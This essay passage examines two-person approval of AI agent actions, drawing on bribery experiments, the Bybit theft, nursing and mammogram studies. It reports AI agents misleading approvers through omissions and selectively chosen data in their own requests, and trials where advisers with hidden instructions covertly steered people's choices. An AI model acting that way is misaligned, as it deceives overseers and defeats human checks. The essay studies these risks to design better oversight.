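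An agent's action can be harder to reverse than a ledger entry. For the command that would delete 4,000 customers, a test run on a copy of the database would show the second approver how many accounts remain. Like the third employee looking at the balances, he would see the action's effect, but before deciding whether to approve it.

These two incidents don't show how often checkers succeed. Payments that a checker rejects don't usually reach the newspapers, so the public record consists almost entirely of failures. Citigroup internally counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to the Irish Times. In a near miss, the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, and no public data show how common they are across the industry.

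### When both people gain by saying yes

The staff in both incidents were trying to get the payment right. Banks also use maker-checker to guard against dishonest employees, on the theory that a dishonest employee will need an accomplice and may not find one. Economists have tested part of this theory in the laboratory by seeing whether two people are harder to bribe than one.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran such an experiment with 192 people at the University of Munich. One player, the briber, had 12 units of money and could send any part to an official. The experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. An official who accepted the money could either do nothing in return or do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost "the public" 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants in the room or on a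 donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

In some groups, two officials decided together, and either could veto. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest choice took effect.

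Pairs of officials completed corrupt deals more often than officials deciding alone, even though either member of a pair could veto a deal. Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time, while pairs did so 47% of the time when each received the full tripled bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each agreed to a quarter of the deals independently, only about 6% would have gone through.

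Schikora also recorded the first votes, which show where the increase came from:

| Share of all possible deals | Full bribe to each official | Bribe split between them |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured the corrupt deal from the start | 23.8% | 21.7% |
| They disagreed, then completed it | 23.1% | 20.4% |
| They disagreed, then dropped it | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| Both opposed it from the start | 44.4% | 39.6% |

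If the first votes had been final, the pairs would have completed 23.8% or 21.7% of the deals, close to the 25% completed by officials acting alone. The other corrupt deals came from pairs in which one official had first voted no. When each official received the full bribe, 73% of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, although the honest official could have stopped the deal by keeping their vote.

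The messages give some idea of why they gave in. Schikora sorted 132 statements and classed 56% as arguments for dealing with the briber in whatever way would earn the most over the remaining rounds. About 12% mentioned the harm to other people. In most conversations where somebody raised that harm, an argument for the profitable choice followed, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

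Even in their first votes, both officials favoured a deal much more often than the 6% that independence would predict. The table implies that each official in a pair initially favoured about 40% of the deals, compared with the 25% that single officials completed. The two also tended to favour the same deals, perhaps because both had seen the same offer and had the same history with the briber. In the groups where each received the full bribe, the correlation between their first votes works out at about 0.33. Knowing that a discussion could follow may also have changed how they voted.

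The experiment is a severe test of dual control because both officials gained from the corrupt deal, whereas a checker at a bank normally gets nothing from a colleague's fraud unless the colleague offers a share. In any single round of the game, an official earned more by keeping the bribe and doing nothing, so corruption could last only if officials saw that the briber would pay again. Pairs seem to have been better at working this out, but that skill would not help with a one-off theft. The sample was also small, with 28 pairs of officials.

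Other results are less discouraging. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to decide whether to offer a bribe. This made no difference when players played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they repeated it. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a University of Passau paper, reports that of these two experiments and one other, two found more corruption under the four-eyes principle and one found less.

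The experiments do not settle whether banks should rotate the people who approve together, as the OCC's handbook recommends. Schikora's pairs had ten rounds in which to build a corrupt routine, which suggests rotation could help, but Schikora did not compare them with pairs who changed partners. In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment, the second person helped only when the game was repeated, which may count against rotation.

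### The frauds nobody attempts

Defenders of dual control can reply that such experiments leave out its main benefit, which is deterrence. Singapore's Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, in its *Governance Guide on Internal Controls* (2018) for co-operatives, classes segregation of duties as a preventive control, one that attempts to "deter or prevent" a loss. An employee who would steal if he could do it alone may never try if he has to approach a colleague first. Records don't show that decision, so counting the errors caught or frauds discovered understates how useful the second approval is.

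Dual control may deter fraud by forcing a would-be fraudster to recruit a colleague, which is a good reason not to judge it by error counts alone. Schikora's game could not have measured this effect, because the experimenter assigned each official a partner and gave both of them the bribe. Nobody had to find an accomplice or risk being reported to an employer for suggesting the corrupt choice. In a bank, the first approach to a colleague may be the most dangerous part of the fraud, and many people would presumably give up at that point.

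But this reply is hard to test. If a department has no known fraud, the rule may have deterred it, the staff may all have been honest, or the fraud may have gone unnoticed. To tell these apart, a bank would have to compare similar departments with and without the rule, or follow one department as the rule changed, and look equally hard for fraud in each case.

The maker-checker rule probably deters fraud more if the system assigns the checker after the employee has made the entry, chooses from a group too large to bribe, and makes the checker's refusal final before the two can talk.

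## What happens when both approvers rely on the same screen and the same AI account?

A bank's software can choose the checker at random and still show them the same screen the maker used. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because the agent requesting permission usually writes the explanation that both approvers read.

### How one error reaches two people

In the database example, the agent cited an empty login date as proof that nobody had used the account. Two engineers who accept this explanation will both approve the command, even if they are paying attention and neither knows what the other decided.

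An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. If the agent had written that no accounts from the acquired company were affected, the colleague might have remembered the acquisition and checked. The actual request doesn't mention the acquisition, so nothing in it would remind him to check.

A rough calculation shows how much a shared summary can weaken a second approval. Suppose the agent's summary hides the problem in 20% of bad actions, and everyone who relies on it misses those. In the other 80%, each approver independently misses 12.5%. Each then misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), like the engineer and her colleague in the earlier examples. But both miss 21.25% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²), compared with 9% if their misses were independent, so the second approver stops only 29% of the bad actions that the first let through. A third approver with the same summary would bring the joint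 miss rate down to about 20.2%, and adding more approvers could not bring it below 20%.

Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard and easy inputs also applies here, except that the summary makes some actions hard to judge. A company can change that by showing the second approver something other than the summary.

### What the two approvers share

The agent's description is the most obvious source that both approvers share, and these descriptions seem to be getting longer. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they adopted AI agents, and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agents. Adoption was associated with a 76.8% increase in the length of the descriptions attached to proposed code changes. Awan treats this as better documentation. It may be, but it also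 gives two reviewers more of the same text to read before they reach the code.

The agent may also choose what data to show. Suppose it attaches the first ten rows in the table that the command would delete. If the developers created their test accounts before the company bought its rival, all ten will be test accounts. The sample is accurate, but both approvers will wrongly conclude from it that the command would delete only test accounts.

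The interface may then show both approvers only part of this, for example by cutting off a long command or leaving out the name of the database.

A suspicious colleague might check the logs to see what the agent did before it made the request. This helps if the database writes the log. If the agent writes the log or can edit it, the colleague is only reading the agent's account again.

Both approvers may also ask an AI assistant whether the command is safe. If the company has only one assistant, both answers come from the same model, though they can feel like separate opinions because each person asks in a private window. If both people paste in the agent's explanation, any mistake in it can affect both answers.

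### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer, so that nobody could empty it alone.

The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, because their screens showed one. The transaction they signed instead gave the thieves control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. Investigators traced the false display to software from the outside company that supplied the wallet.

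The Bybit signers were different people with different keys, and their signatures were genuine. But they all relied on one supplier's display to learn what they were signing, so the thieves had to falsify only that display. Another signer who relied on it would have added very little protection. Reading it carefully would not have helped either, whereas in the Revlon payment someone who understood the screen could have seen the mistake. A Bybit signer needed another way to find out what the transaction would do, such as decoding it on a separate computer with another supplier's software.

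### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An adviser can also push two people towards the same decision without telling either of them anything false. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic, October 2026). They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and had set the threshold for extending it at a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

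Each analyst had to make four technical choices before making a recommendation, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Each choice had two defensible options and could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour (its "lean"). The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

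The analysts matched the agent's lean 86% of the time; they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Changing the lean from one option to the other raised the share who chose the second option by 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

Many of these analysts probably had no view of their own. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Having a view gave only partial protection. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent spoke. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched sides, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading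 the background material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's alternatives on two choices.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it, but the difference was not statistically significant. By then, the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the coin flips were correct for 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been correct for 61%.

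Afterwards, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices without looking back at the conversation. Most correctly remembered what they had chosen. In their explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent's lean every time were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once, averaging 71 and 73 out of 100.

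KIberblick lists several limitations of the trial, taken from the paper. The agent had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary agent may do less insistently. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

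### Two approvers with the same adviser

The trial studied people working separately, but its results can be used to estimate how often two approvers would agree if one agent advised both. Let p be the probability that a person follows the lean. Two people make the same choice if both follow the lean or both reject it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.86, the two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.74 + 0.02, or about 76%. If their agents had separate coin flips, they would agree only 50% of the time. The correlation between their choices is (2p − 1)² = 0.72², or about 0.52. The confidence interval for the 72-point effect gives a range of 0.36 to 0.69 for this correlation.

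The shares who followed the lean on each choice, as 新智元 reports them, give a more detailed estimate:

| Choice | Followed the lean | Two people with the same lean would agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 85% | 0.71 |
| How much weight to give each farm | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Which statistical comparison to use | 82% | 70% | 0.41 |
| Which farms to include | 81% | 69% | 0.38 |

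These figures assume that the agent leans the same way with both people, that neither person influences the other afterwards, and that each is as likely to follow the agent towards one option as towards the other. If most analysts would have preferred one option anyway, they would agree more than half the time even without a shared adviser. The figures also assume that approvers behave like the analysts, who worked with the agent for about an hour. An approver who spends a minute on a request has less time both to be persuaded and to form a separate view.

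The trial's choices had no right answer, so the 0.52 is a correlation between judgments, not errors. It doesn't belong in the earlier formula for joint misses. To show correlated errors, an experiment needs decisions that people can get wrong.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues ran an experiment with 233 people, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best, but some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse one. Those advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with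 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The experiment did not test pairs of people, but if one adviser can move most of its users towards the same wrong answer, two approvers who consult it will tend to make the same mistake.

An auditor would have trouble detecting this from the approvals. If 15% of people mention the agent when they explain a choice, and whether one approver mentions it doesn't depend on whether the other does, neither will mention it in about 72% of pairs (0.85 × 0.85). In those pairs, the auditor would see two people giving similar reasons that appear to be their own. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues conclude that a signature under a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgment.

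Giving each approver a separate copy of the same agent may not help much. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the runs are independent, two copies would both choose that set about 83% of the time. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers also warn that teams sharing one model could reach a false consensus, which could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. A model from another developer might have different leans, but a company would have to measure them before relying on the difference.

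### What counts as separate evidence

The second approver's evidence is separate if a mistake in what the first approver saw would not also appear in it. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists by the AI research institute Ai2, gives some idea of what to look for. Before relying on an agent's data analysis, a person has to know how the agent did it, what files it opened and whether a repeat would give the same results. An approver can find out most of this without asking the agent.

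The raw command or change is the easiest evidence to get. It protects against a description that doesn't match the action, like the one at Bybit, provided the approver gets it without going through the same display. It would not be enough for the database command, because the engineer had already read the exact line and found it sensible.

The second approver can use the original request to check whether the action matches what the requester wanted. The engineer asked the agent to clear out test accounts, and the agent proposed deleting accounts with no login date. A colleague who reads her request first may notice that the descriptions differ and ask whether they cover the same accounts. If he reads the agent's explanation first, he may miss the difference, because the agent treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

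A record that the agent cannot change is stronger evidence. The company's billing system, for example, would show invoices for many of the 4,000 customers. But if the agent can change the billing records too, an earlier mistake by the agent may already have altered them, and the two systems will then agree on the same error.

The second approver can also run a test, such as the row count or the trial run on a copy of the database. He should write the query himself, because if he asks the agent for a count, it may count only the accounts it has already classified as test accounts and report 300. Even then, he needs to know that the engineer expected to delete about 300 accounts, or he would have no reason to question a count of 4,300.

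The second approver therefore needs at least one piece of information that neither the agent nor the first approver selected. Attaching more material to each request isn't enough, because two approvers who get the same longer package may agree more often without catching more mistakes.

### Is raw evidence worth the extra work?

Raw evidence takes longer to read than a summary, and the reader may misunderstand it. Bybit's signers had hardware devices separate from the false display, but the devices showed the transaction in a coded form that very few people could interpret. An approver given 2,000 lines of code and no explanation might do worse than one given a good one-paragraph summary.

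There is good evidence that AI explanations can help. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails staff have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money). Security analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent's explanations and the order in which it queued the emails both contributed to the gain in efficiency. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The agent was also explaining other people's emails, whereas an agent that requests approval explains its own plan, and any misunderstanding behind the plan is likely to affect the explanation too.

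The trial with the farming cooperative also offers some evidence that summaries and AI help are useful. Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, 3 made serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the agent probably prevented some mistakes. Taking it away from both approvers might do a company more harm than good.

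People don't seem to rely less on AI advice when it is worse. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed to be fair as one that was. If approvers behave the same way, the AI's summary will improve or worsen their decisions depending on its quality, and they won't know whether it is misleading.

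Choosing more skilled approvers may not solve this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six is a small group, but difficult cases matter most for a second approver because the first has usually stopped the easy ones. In the cooperative trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

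*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about expertise. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution but has no similar way to choose between two defensible methods. The study also suggests that the extra time is a real drawback, even for experts.

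A second approver who works from separate evidence can be less accurate than the first and still be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, two people who shared a summary together missed 21.25% of bad actions. If the first approver misses 30% and the second's misses are independent of the first's, the second could miss about 70% and the pair would still do as well (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). If the second missed 50%, the pair would miss only 15%. The advantage shrinks if the raw evidence is hardest to understand in the cases where the summary is misleading.

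The second approver can also use both if he looks at the separate evidence first and writes down a provisional answer before reading the agent's explanation. In the cooperative trial, analysts who had already stated a preference kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, while analysts overall went against the agent's lean only 14% of the time. Those with a preference may have been more stubborn, and most of them still gave way. But the analysts had no fact that could settle the choice. A colleague who has counted 4,300 rows has a specific reason to question an explanation that accounts for only 300.

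Separate evidence can also be easy to read. The row count is a single number that the colleague can get in a few seconds. For a transaction like Bybit's, somebody has to build a second tool that translates the code into plain language, and the company should get that tool from a different supplier.

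## Should the second approver know what the first one decided?

A colleague with his own evidence about the database command may use that evidence differently if he knows the engineer has already approved the command. He might stop looking sooner because someone competent has already looked. Or he might find something odd and assume that she noticed it too and had a good reason to go ahead. But if her decision is hidden from him, he may miss something she learned that would help him.

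Most of the evidence on blind and primed checks comes from inspectors, nurses and radiologists, and it doesn't all agree.

### Checkers with three jobs and checkers with one

Cymek and Manzey (2022) ran two experiments in a simulated chemical plant. Volunteers did three jobs at once. One was quality control, which they did either alone or as one of two successive checkers. In one experiment, the second checker did not see the first one's ratings, and neither checker put in less effort than people who worked alone. In the other, second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner and checked far less themselves. They didn't put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone, and they found fewer defects. Cymek writes in the 2024 paper that pairs still found more defects than single checkers in both experiments.

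That paper tests whether the same thing happens when people have only one task. Volunteers searched 320 imitation mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise, and had to ignore the letter F. Each image stayed blurred except where the volunteer moved the mouse, so the computer could record how much of it they searched and for how long. Only 32 of the images contained an E, and there were 36 Es in total. A coloured frame warned volunteers who were taking too long.

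The blind experiment had 60 people, of whom 20 worked alone, 19 inspected first and 21 inspected second. The paired inspectors believed that a partner was searching the same images, but neither saw the other's marks. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. All three groups took about the same time and searched between 87% and 90% of the image area. Out of every nine targets, people working alone found 3.6 on average, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, but these differences were not significant. A pair found 6.4, or 71%, and covered 98% of the area. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for one person.

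These averages imply that second inspectors found roughly 42% of the targets that first inspectors missed, compared with 46% of all targets, so the two inspectors' misses were close to independent.

The primed experiment had 57 people, 19 in each group. Second inspectors now saw marks they thought their partner had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for all 27 targets in the first three-quarters of the images and to miss all nine in the last quarter, as though a good partner had become tired.

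| Primed experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Image area searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap may exist because first inspectors knew somebody would see their marks and worked harder. Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than either other group and did not find significantly fewer targets. But with 19 people in each group and only nine targets to find, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

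The last quarter is most like a second approval, because an E that the partner left unmarked corresponds to a bad action that the engineer approved. Second inspectors found 34% of these Es, almost the same as the 36% that people found when working alone. The drop in false alarms is harder to apply to approvals. The scripted partner never marked anything wrongly, and second inspectors had seen 27 correct examples before the partner failed, which may have taught them what a target looked like. A second approver who sees only that the engineer clicked "approve" gets no such examples.

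Primed pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter and blind pairs found 70%, so Cymek saw no clear advantage for either method. But Cymek constructed the primed pairs by combining each second inspector's results with those of a first inspector whose marks the second had never seen.

Cymek suggests that effort may have fallen so much more in the chemical plant because the workload there was heavier. If so, the 2022 result is probably the better guide to AI approvals, since an engineer who gets a permission request is usually busy with something else. Two people who monitor the same machine at the same time can also put in less effort, even though neither has an earlier verdict to rely on.

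### Two signatures on a children's ward

Hospitals have tried for years to require blind checks before nurses give certain medicines. One nurse prepares the dose, and a second works through the prescription, calculation and preparation separately. In practice, the first nurse often names the drug and dose when asking for the check, which primes the second nurse.

Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that 92.5% of those 3,563 doses received a primed check, 6.5% an incomplete check or none, and 1% a fully independent one. The nurses usually double-checked a dose when policy required it, but almost never did so independently.

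Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 for the rest. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, takes this as evidence that double checks, as nurses usually do them, have no safety benefit. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, because it is observational and few of the doses that required a check went without one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study also can't compare blind checks with primed ones, because only 36 of the mandatory checks were independent.

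Some primed checks may have helped. When policy let nurses choose which doses to double-check, the doses they chose had 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps they asked for help when they were unsure, and colleagues who knew this had a reason to look closely.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or can't find a free colleague, and because many checks seem unnecessary. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but they independently recalculated the dose in fewer than a third of cases. Working alone matters most at this step, because a nurse who has heard the answer can easily repeat the same wrong calculation.

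Sutherland, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's units in the north of England for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024). The hospitals required two registered nurses to sign for most medicines, and nurses had come to use primed checks to get the second signature. One nurse would hold up the bottle and say what it was and how much she wanted, and the other would say yes or no. Sutherland and colleagues call the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating a check on a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

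A second signature based on the nurse's reasoning provides almost no evidence about whether today's dose is right. The reasoning is understandable, since most repeated doses are correct, just as most permission requests are harmless.

People who do these checks tend to believe in them anyway. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Almost all thought the added safety justified the resources (92%) and were certain they did their own checks correctly (96%). Yet 28% said the check was often a superficial routine, and 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake. Fifteen percent admitted they sometimes relied too much on the other person, and 30% said some of their colleagues did.

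In a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), Westbrook's group tested whether blind checks work better when nurses really do them. In two-hour simulations, pairs drawn from 82 nurses at two children's hospitals gave medicines that contained planted errors, using either single checks or independent double checks. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%, so the second nurse cut the errors that got through by about a third. If each nurse had missed errors at the single-check rate, independently of the other, the cut would have been about two-thirds.

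The whole gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses also caught fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than they did alone, so knowing that somebody would check after them seems to have made them less careful, even though the check was blind. Each set of medicines took about five minutes longer with two checkers.

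The trial compares a blind second check with no second check, so it doesn't show how a primed check would have performed. Hospital studies provide little evidence on this. Of the 13 that *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed, only three reported whether and how they distinguished blind checks from primed ones.

Westbrook wants hospitals to drop most mandatory double checks and let nurses ask for one when they think they need it. She cites an American children's intensive-care unit that dropped them for high-risk medicines and had no increase in errors over 40 months. NIHR (2025), Britain's public funder of health research, is paying for a five-year programme that includes a trial of single checking. In the double checks these proposals concern, the second nurse nearly always knows the first one's answer before checking. The proposals are a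 reason to doubt that adding a second signature will do much by itself.

### Mammograms and a fingerprint

Radiologists have much more data on blinding. In breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The screening software has a blind setting that replaces the first reader's opinion with "Entered". About a third of the women had a blinded second reader.

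When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision. This second case is closer to approving an AI action, because the second approver usually sees only the actions that the first let through. Knowing about an all-clear seems to have made no difference, possibly because first readers cleared about 95% of the women, so a second reader would have expected an all-clear anyway.

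A Dutch study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, is less reassuring. Blind reading found 83% of the cancers and non-blind reading found 76%. The study's 87,487 mammograms came from a programme that alternated between the two methods every month, so it tests cause and effect better than a comparison between centres that chose their own method. As Cooper and colleagues note, the programme had no third reader to settle disagreements. The extra cancers therefore presumably came from second readers flagging mammograms that the first reader had judged normal.

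For every 1,000 women in that programme, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers during screening but also recall 4.4 more women. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, by Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, followed the women from the same programme. Biopsies that found no cancer increased with blind reading, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens for those guided by ultrasound and from 4.7 to 5.9 for those guided by X-ray.

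In England, by contrast, centres recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (3.96%) than when not (4.16%), with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. This is probably because English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, who can dismiss a mistaken recall. If the second reader simply goes along with the first, the case doesn't get that review. But centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways, since their first readers also recalled fewer women, even though a first reader has no earlier verdict to see.

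Whether blinding raises or lowers false alarms therefore depends on the rule for disagreements. If either approver can veto an action, blinding should increase both detections and false alarms, as it did in the Netherlands. If a third person settles disagreements, blinding may reduce false alarms.

Fingerprint examiners took up the question after a famous mistake. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of their unit, who both knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed the match. The Spanish police disagreed in April, but the FBI arrested Mayfield in May. An expert appointed by the court then also confirmed the match. The Spanish police soon identified the print as an Algerian man's, and Mayfield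 was released after two weeks in custody.

It's hard to know whether blind verification would have prevented the misidentification, though the case is a natural argument for it and the FBI's laboratory later adopted it for some comparisons. The US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the two prints were unusually similar and that the examiners had let Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the blurred one from Madrid. A blind verifier with the same two prints could have made the same mistake. The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion when they rejected it. They had done their own comparison and did not work for the FBI, which may have mattered more than whether they knew.

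### When it makes sense to go along

People who follow an earlier verdict are often using good evidence. In the earlier example, 2% of requests are bad and the two approvers make their errors independently. Suppose the second approver has checked a request, found what looks like a problem, and would refuse it on his own evidence.

Before he checks, the odds that a request is bad are 2 to 98. He finds a problem in 70% of bad requests and 5% of good ones, so his finding multiplies the odds by 14 and the chance that the request is bad rises to 22%. Then he learns that the engineer approved it. She approves 30% of bad requests and 95% of good ones, so her approval multiplies the odds by about 0.32:

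odds of bad = (2/98) × (0.70/0.05) × (0.30/0.95) ≈ 0.09

Once the second approver knows the first one's verdict, the chance that the action is bad is about 8.3%. If letting a bad action through is nine times as bad as refusing a good one, he should refuse whenever that chance is above 10%. He therefore approves the action, which he would have refused without knowing the verdict.

Suppose the second approver finds a problem but approves anyway, because he knows the first approver said yes and correctly weighs that against what he found. He would also have approved if he had found nothing wrong, so his approval doesn't depend on what he saw. The log shows two approvals, and nobody else learns that he found a problem.

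The loss is easier to see with a third approver who also independently finds a problem. She sees two approvals but realises that the second adds no information, so, like the colleague, she puts the chance that the request is bad at 8.3% and approves it. Yet two of the three people have now found a problem. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have put the chance at 56% and stopped the request. This is an information cascade, which Science of Intelligence, a German research cluster, describes as a risk whenever people decide in sequence and early choices influence later ones.

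The colleague's reasoning also depends on how carefully the engineer checked. If she stops only 5% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, she is equally likely to approve a good request or a bad one, so he should ignore her approval. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approver who sees a colleague's "yes" usually can't tell whether the colleague spent ten minutes checking or just clicked.

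Some evidence suggests that people adjust to how good their partner is. Cymek describes a laboratory study by Conte and Jacobs (1997) in which people who checked a document second spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first checker, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, which used images of a copper part, some second inspectors were told that their partner was highly experienced, although the partner had found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors did as well as those who were told nothing about their partner, and they could see the partner's misses for themselves. A second approver can rarely see the first approver's mistakes, because a mistaken approval looks the same as a correct one until the action causes a problem.

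The second approver should also give the first approval little weight if it couldn't have reflected what he found. The engineer approved the database command without counting the rows. If he counts 4,300 rows, her approval doesn't make that number any less worrying, because she would have approved the command with or without the extra customers.

Blinding doesn't completely prevent this kind of deference. If both people must approve, the colleague's refusal changes the outcome only when the engineer has said yes. A colleague who thought this through could therefore assume that she has approved, arrive at the same 8.3%, and approve as well without seeing her verdict. Most people probably don't reason this way about a permission request, but the possibility is a good reason to ask the second approver what he found as well as whether the action should go ahead.

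### Verdict first, comparison afterwards

Sharing the first verdict can save the second approver time, and in Cymek's primed experiment it was associated with fewer false alarms. If the engineer also passes on her reasons, he can test the weakest of them, whereas a blind checker may spend ten minutes on parts of the command that nobody doubts. But the Dutch screening results and the chemical-plant experiment suggest that second checkers catch more when they have to form their own view. For an action that could destroy data, this better detection probably outweighs the time saved.

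A company can keep much of the benefit of both hiding and sharing verdicts by having each person record one before they compare. The software sends the request to the engineer and her colleague at the same time, and each writes down yes or no and one line about what they checked. The software hides each verdict until both are in, as the English screening software can do for the second reader, and then shows them both answers. The action goes ahead if both said yes and waits if they disagree.

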